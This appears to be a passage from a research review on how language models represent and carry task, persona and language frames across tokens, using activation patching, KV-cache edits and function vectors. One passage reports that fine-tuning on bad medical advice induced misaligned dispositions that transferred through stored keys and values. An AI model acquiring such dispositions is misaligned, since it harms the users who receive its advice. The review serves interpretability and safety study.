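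| Experiment | Kept in one place | Built up across layers | Read afresh at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the frame's contribution at one token | the frame is lost | the frame weakens, depending on the layer | little changes |
| Copy one token's activity into a prompt without the relevant text | the frame appears and lasts | this works only from layers where enough evidence has gathered | the frame fades after a few tokens |
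| Change the stored keys and values of earlier tokens | this works only at the right place | this works only in the layers that gather evidence | the frame changes in whatever the model writes next |

These accounts can overlap, since a model could reread the text at every token and still need several layers to determine the frame each time.

*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a test of how the frame develops across layers. The experimenter blocks all attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards. The model can then use only the information it has already gathered at the tokens of the sentence to be translated, and if that doesn't include the task, it fails to translate. Varying the starting layer shows the point at which the model no longer needs the examples. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied the test to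 tasks with several steps and found that models pick up different steps at different layers. This agrees with the finding by Yang and colleagues that label words overtake the rest of the vocabulary only in the deeper layers. Both results suggest that the frame builds up gradually as the model processes one token, but they don't show whether the model reuses the result for the next token or has to build it again.

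### A persona and a task in one prompt

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that specify both a persona and a task, using four prompts for each combination.

| | Neutral task | Specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | a thoughtful person advises on a hard decision | a thoughtful person reviews a software design |
| Specific persona | a senior engineer advises on a hard decision | a senior engineer reviews a software design |

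Let *h* be the residual stream at the same layer and the last token of each prompt. Then:

persona effect = *h*(specific persona, neutral task) − *h*(both neutral)

task effect = *h*(neutral persona, specific task) − *h*(both neutral)

predicted sum = *h*(both neutral) + persona effect + task effect

If the two effects add, the predicted sum equals the activity on the full prompt. Suppose the activity is (1, 1) when the persona and task are both neutral, (3, 1) with only the persona and (1, 4) with only the task. The predicted sum is then (3, 4), and if the full prompt gives (3, 5), the interaction is (0, 1).

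Xu overwrote the actual activity on the full prompt with the predicted sum and measured the KL divergence over the next ten tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, with personas such as Yoda and Karl Marx, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.03 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. The sum is therefore a very good substitute in early layers and a poor one in later layers. The same pattern held at the first two tokens of the answer and in two small Qwen models.

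But the full prompt still described the persona, so later layers could use the description again to make up for anything the sum lacked. A second test suggests that they did. For 24 combinations, Xu searched the first 80 tokens of each answer for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer.

| Prompt | Change at the last token, layer 14 | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|---|
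| Full | none | 16 of 24 |
| Full | replaced with the predicted sum | 14 of 24 |
| Full | persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona | none | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona effect did no more harm than inserting the sum. The model hardly needed the persona's contribution at this token, so the test can't show that the sum carries the persona.

Xu then inserted the sum into a prompt that gave the task to "a thoughtful person". Without insertion, the median divergence from the full prompt's answers was 3.05. The sum lowered it to 2.84, and an exact copy of the activity from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, about 13 percent of the way to a perfect match. Inserting the sum at up to nine layers didn't help. The exact copy should have worked far better if the model kept the persona at the last token, so the result favours the view that the model keeps reading the persona from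 earlier tokens.

### Changing what the model has stored

Editing the keys and values can test that account directly. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a question about a dead sourdough starter as Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency-room veteran. As the model wrote, they replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run in which it played Priya, an anxious novice programmer.

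Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of Priya's typical phrases per 100 words in fairly varied text. Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced none. Replacing layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, and replacing all layers produced 24.8, but both made the text repetitive ("three months, three months, three months"). The replaced values were about equally close to Priya's in all three bands, so closeness alone didn't predict the behaviour.

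Steering the residual stream at one late layer worked much less well. At each new token, the model's activity moved back by almost exactly the amount Sun and colleagues had added, as expected if the model inferred the persona again from the stored text. However, the transplanted keys and values included those for words Priya had written in her own run, so the model may partly have been continuing her answer. The experiment also covers only one pair of personas and ten short answers per condition.

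Beckmann and Butlin avoided the first problem by leaving the text unchanged. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the stored keys and values towards the Assistant by about 15 percent, in layers 32 to 47 and only at tokens the model had written. Each version was asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. Over 12 further questions, the edit lowered a judge's score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

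In a companion test, they held the model near the Assistant persona only while it was writing. This barely changed its activity on the user's messages, so the persona doesn't seem to stay active while the model reads. The two results, which they call preliminary, suggest that the model resumes a persona partly by attending to what it stored while writing its earlier answers.

A model may rely on what it stored at later tokens rather than on the words that originally determined its decision. In one prompt from *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), a customer-service rule allows cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", so changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision from "cancel" to "deny". When Li updated the stored keys and values for the status but not for any later tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still decided as if the order were pending. Recomputing the keys and values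 for all the later tokens as well changed the decision completely.

The model had already computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. In Qwen3 and Llama models, copying the eight most influential of these tokens recovered 74 to 79 percent of the change in the decision, compared with at most 3.5 percent for eight random ones. The difference was smaller in a repeat with Gemma and Mistral models, at 95 percent for the influential tokens and 48 percent for random ones. When Li inserted stored conclusions that contradicted the status, the model's decision matched those conclusions rather than the status.

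A model could store a frame such as "this is a translation task" in the same way as a decision about one order. It would write the conclusion at a few tokens and retrieve it at later ones. The account that the frame is stored in one place and the account that the model reads the context afresh would then each be partly right. Ablation at a line break could change the frame even though the text there doesn't mention the task.

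### Task states that appear just before the answer

Tasks seem easier than personas to insert at a single token, since a task vector often makes a model do the task without examples. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens' activity can do this. They gave Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) examples in the form "Q: true A: false", followed by a new question and a final "A:". For each task, they found the layer at which copying the activity at the final colon into a prompt without examples best restored the task. They then searched for the best layer for each of the other tokens in the layout, including "Q", the colon after it and the line break before "A", copying its activity onto the matching token.

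The model's state at the final colon carried the task for 12 of 14 simple tasks, and copying it worked better when the prompt gave more examples. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list, where copying the state recovered less than half the accuracy that 32 examples gave. For most tasks, copying the state at any other token restored almost no accuracy.

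The other tokens also contained information about the task. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt contained from the activity at a single token, and these were almost always right at every token of the layout. Differences in vocabulary can explain part of this, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary. Information that identifies the task is therefore present through most of the prompt, but a state that can make another run perform the task appears mainly just before an answer. An experimenter who relied on a classifier would miss this difference and conclude that the model holds the task throughout.

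The state can also be short-lived. When each question called for several different tasks in a row, copying the state at the colon usually produced only the first answer. States for the later tasks appeared at the commas before their answers, but copying the states at the commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks.

These results count against a single task state that persists through the whole context. They fit a model that assembles the task when needed from information spread over earlier tokens. But Li and colleagues copied one token at one layer at a time, so each copy would fail if a task state existed but was spread over several tokens.

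### Steering a task without a readable answer

The logit lens is a common way to look for a model's answer inside it. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer and reads off the most likely tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared the lens with function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. The paper counted steering with function vectors as successful if accuracy was above 10 percent, and the lens as successful if the right answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10 percent of the time at the best layer.

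| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In one of the ten cases, naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88 percent accuracy, but the lens put the right answer in its top ten at most 5.6 percent of the time. A small trained network could decode the answer in five cases, and no decoder succeeded in the other five. The vectors themselves were also unreadable, with the lens turning even very effective ones into unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

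Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The lens scores came from unsteered runs and counted only the next token, whereas steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so it should find the right capital there whenever a steered model is about to write it. But even on steered runs, the lens found the capital at most 8 percent of the time at any layer, so the steered model may often have written something else first.

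The unreadable vectors show that a vector can select a task without containing its answers. Steering worked best in early layers, around layer 6 for capitals, while answers became readable only from about layer 22. This suggests that the vector sets the task and later layers compute the answer, which fits both a gate and a gradual build-up. So failing to read an answer at some layer is poor evidence that the layer has no information about the task.

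### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran four tests on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests measured whether removing a head harms performance on a particular kind of problem, whether a classifier can read the task from the head's activity, whether restoring the head's original activity in the same prompt repairs the harm, and whether inserting that activity into a different prompt transfers the computation.

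In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five attention heads lowered the log probability of correct answers by 1.9 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.5 on any other kind of problem. Restoring the leading head at the prompt tokens undid 82 percent of the harm from removing it. Its activity also contained readable information about the task. Many researchers would conclude from this evidence that the head represents which operation to perform.

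Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which multiplied the probability of the addition answer by about 3.4. But copying from another subtraction problem multiplied it by 3.8. The head carried something general about the prompt, and without the second comparison the first result would have looked like a transfer of addition. In a table of representative cases, all eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth.

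To test whether the method could detect a successful transfer, Quirke added a function vector to prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27 to 80 percent. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, so a failed transfer into such a prompt may only mean that the written instruction overrode it. The results show that the first three tests together can't establish that a head carries an operation. They don't rule out that some head does, because the full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

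Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, transferred an operation from numbers to letters in Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to give the next or the previous item in a cycle of 16 numbers or 16 letters. Shan took the difference in the model's activity between "previous" and "next" prompts for one number and added it to the activity on a prompt asking for the letter after "i". This moved probability away from "j" and towards "h". The effect was larger than that of differences between other operations or random vectors of equal length. The transfer also worked from letters to numbers.

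Only this one of the 36 combinations fixed in advance passed in both halves of the data. However, the model did the underlying tasks well enough to test only 12 combinations in the first half and six in the second. Shan changed the whole residual stream at the last token before the answer, in layers 20 and 21, while Quirke copied the outputs of selected heads. So an operation may be present at one token as the sum of many heads' contributions, even if no single head carries it.

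### Whether task, language and persona differ

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours of several kinds. To compare the behaviours, they had each original model answer using keys and values from its fine-tuned version, and had the fine-tuned version answer using the original's.

| Behaviour learned in fine-tuning | Original model with the fine-tuned model's keys and values | Fine-tuned model with the original's keys and values |
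|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German | mostly acquires it | mostly loses it |
| Dispositions, such as the misalignment that follows training on bad medical advice | acquires much of it | mostly loses it |
| Skills, such as extracting records or converting Georgian spelling to sounds | mostly doesn't acquire it | mostly keeps it, unless the keys and values of the answer are replaced too |

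German answers and bad dispositions thus depend mainly on how the model processed the prompt, while skills depend on the weights it uses as it writes. A few tokens accounted for most of the transfer, especially those in the system prompt and the markers between the user's message and the answer. These tokens were identical in every training example, so training could attach the behaviour to them. This suggests that the model stores its reading of the context at a few positions that later tokens attend to. That may not hold for all training, since models fine-tuned at higher learning rates, or on all their weights, depended less on the stored keys and values.

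The skills in this experiment, such as extracting records, are closer to accuracy within a frame than to the choice of frame. A model could identify the task as extracting records and still be unable to do it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models store languages and personas in the prompt and handle tasks elsewhere.

The studies of personas and tasks also differ in how much text the model writes. Most tests of task vectors end after a word or two, whereas Xu compared ten tokens and searched 80. When Li and colleagues asked for several different answers, a task inserted at one token faded too. The apparent difference between tasks and personas may therefore come mostly from the length of the output. For language, the fallbacks after ablation don't show whether a change at one token would fade, because the experimenters removed the same neurons at every token. A fair comparison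 would insert a task, a language and a persona into the same model at the same token, then measure how many tokens each one lasts.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Work inside leading commercial models is rarer and has mostly addressed other questions. For instance, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Beckmann and Butlin cite one relevant case, in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had begun the new line. Although this case concerns only one word, it resembles the conclusions stored at line breaks in much smaller models.

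The largest models may also behave differently because they often reason at length before answering. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, changing only the stored keys and values for the order's status changed its decision, so it had read the status again. A model that does this may depend less on what it stored when it first processed the prompt. An ablation that changes its frame when it answers in one word might therefore have no effect when it writes a page of reasoning first.
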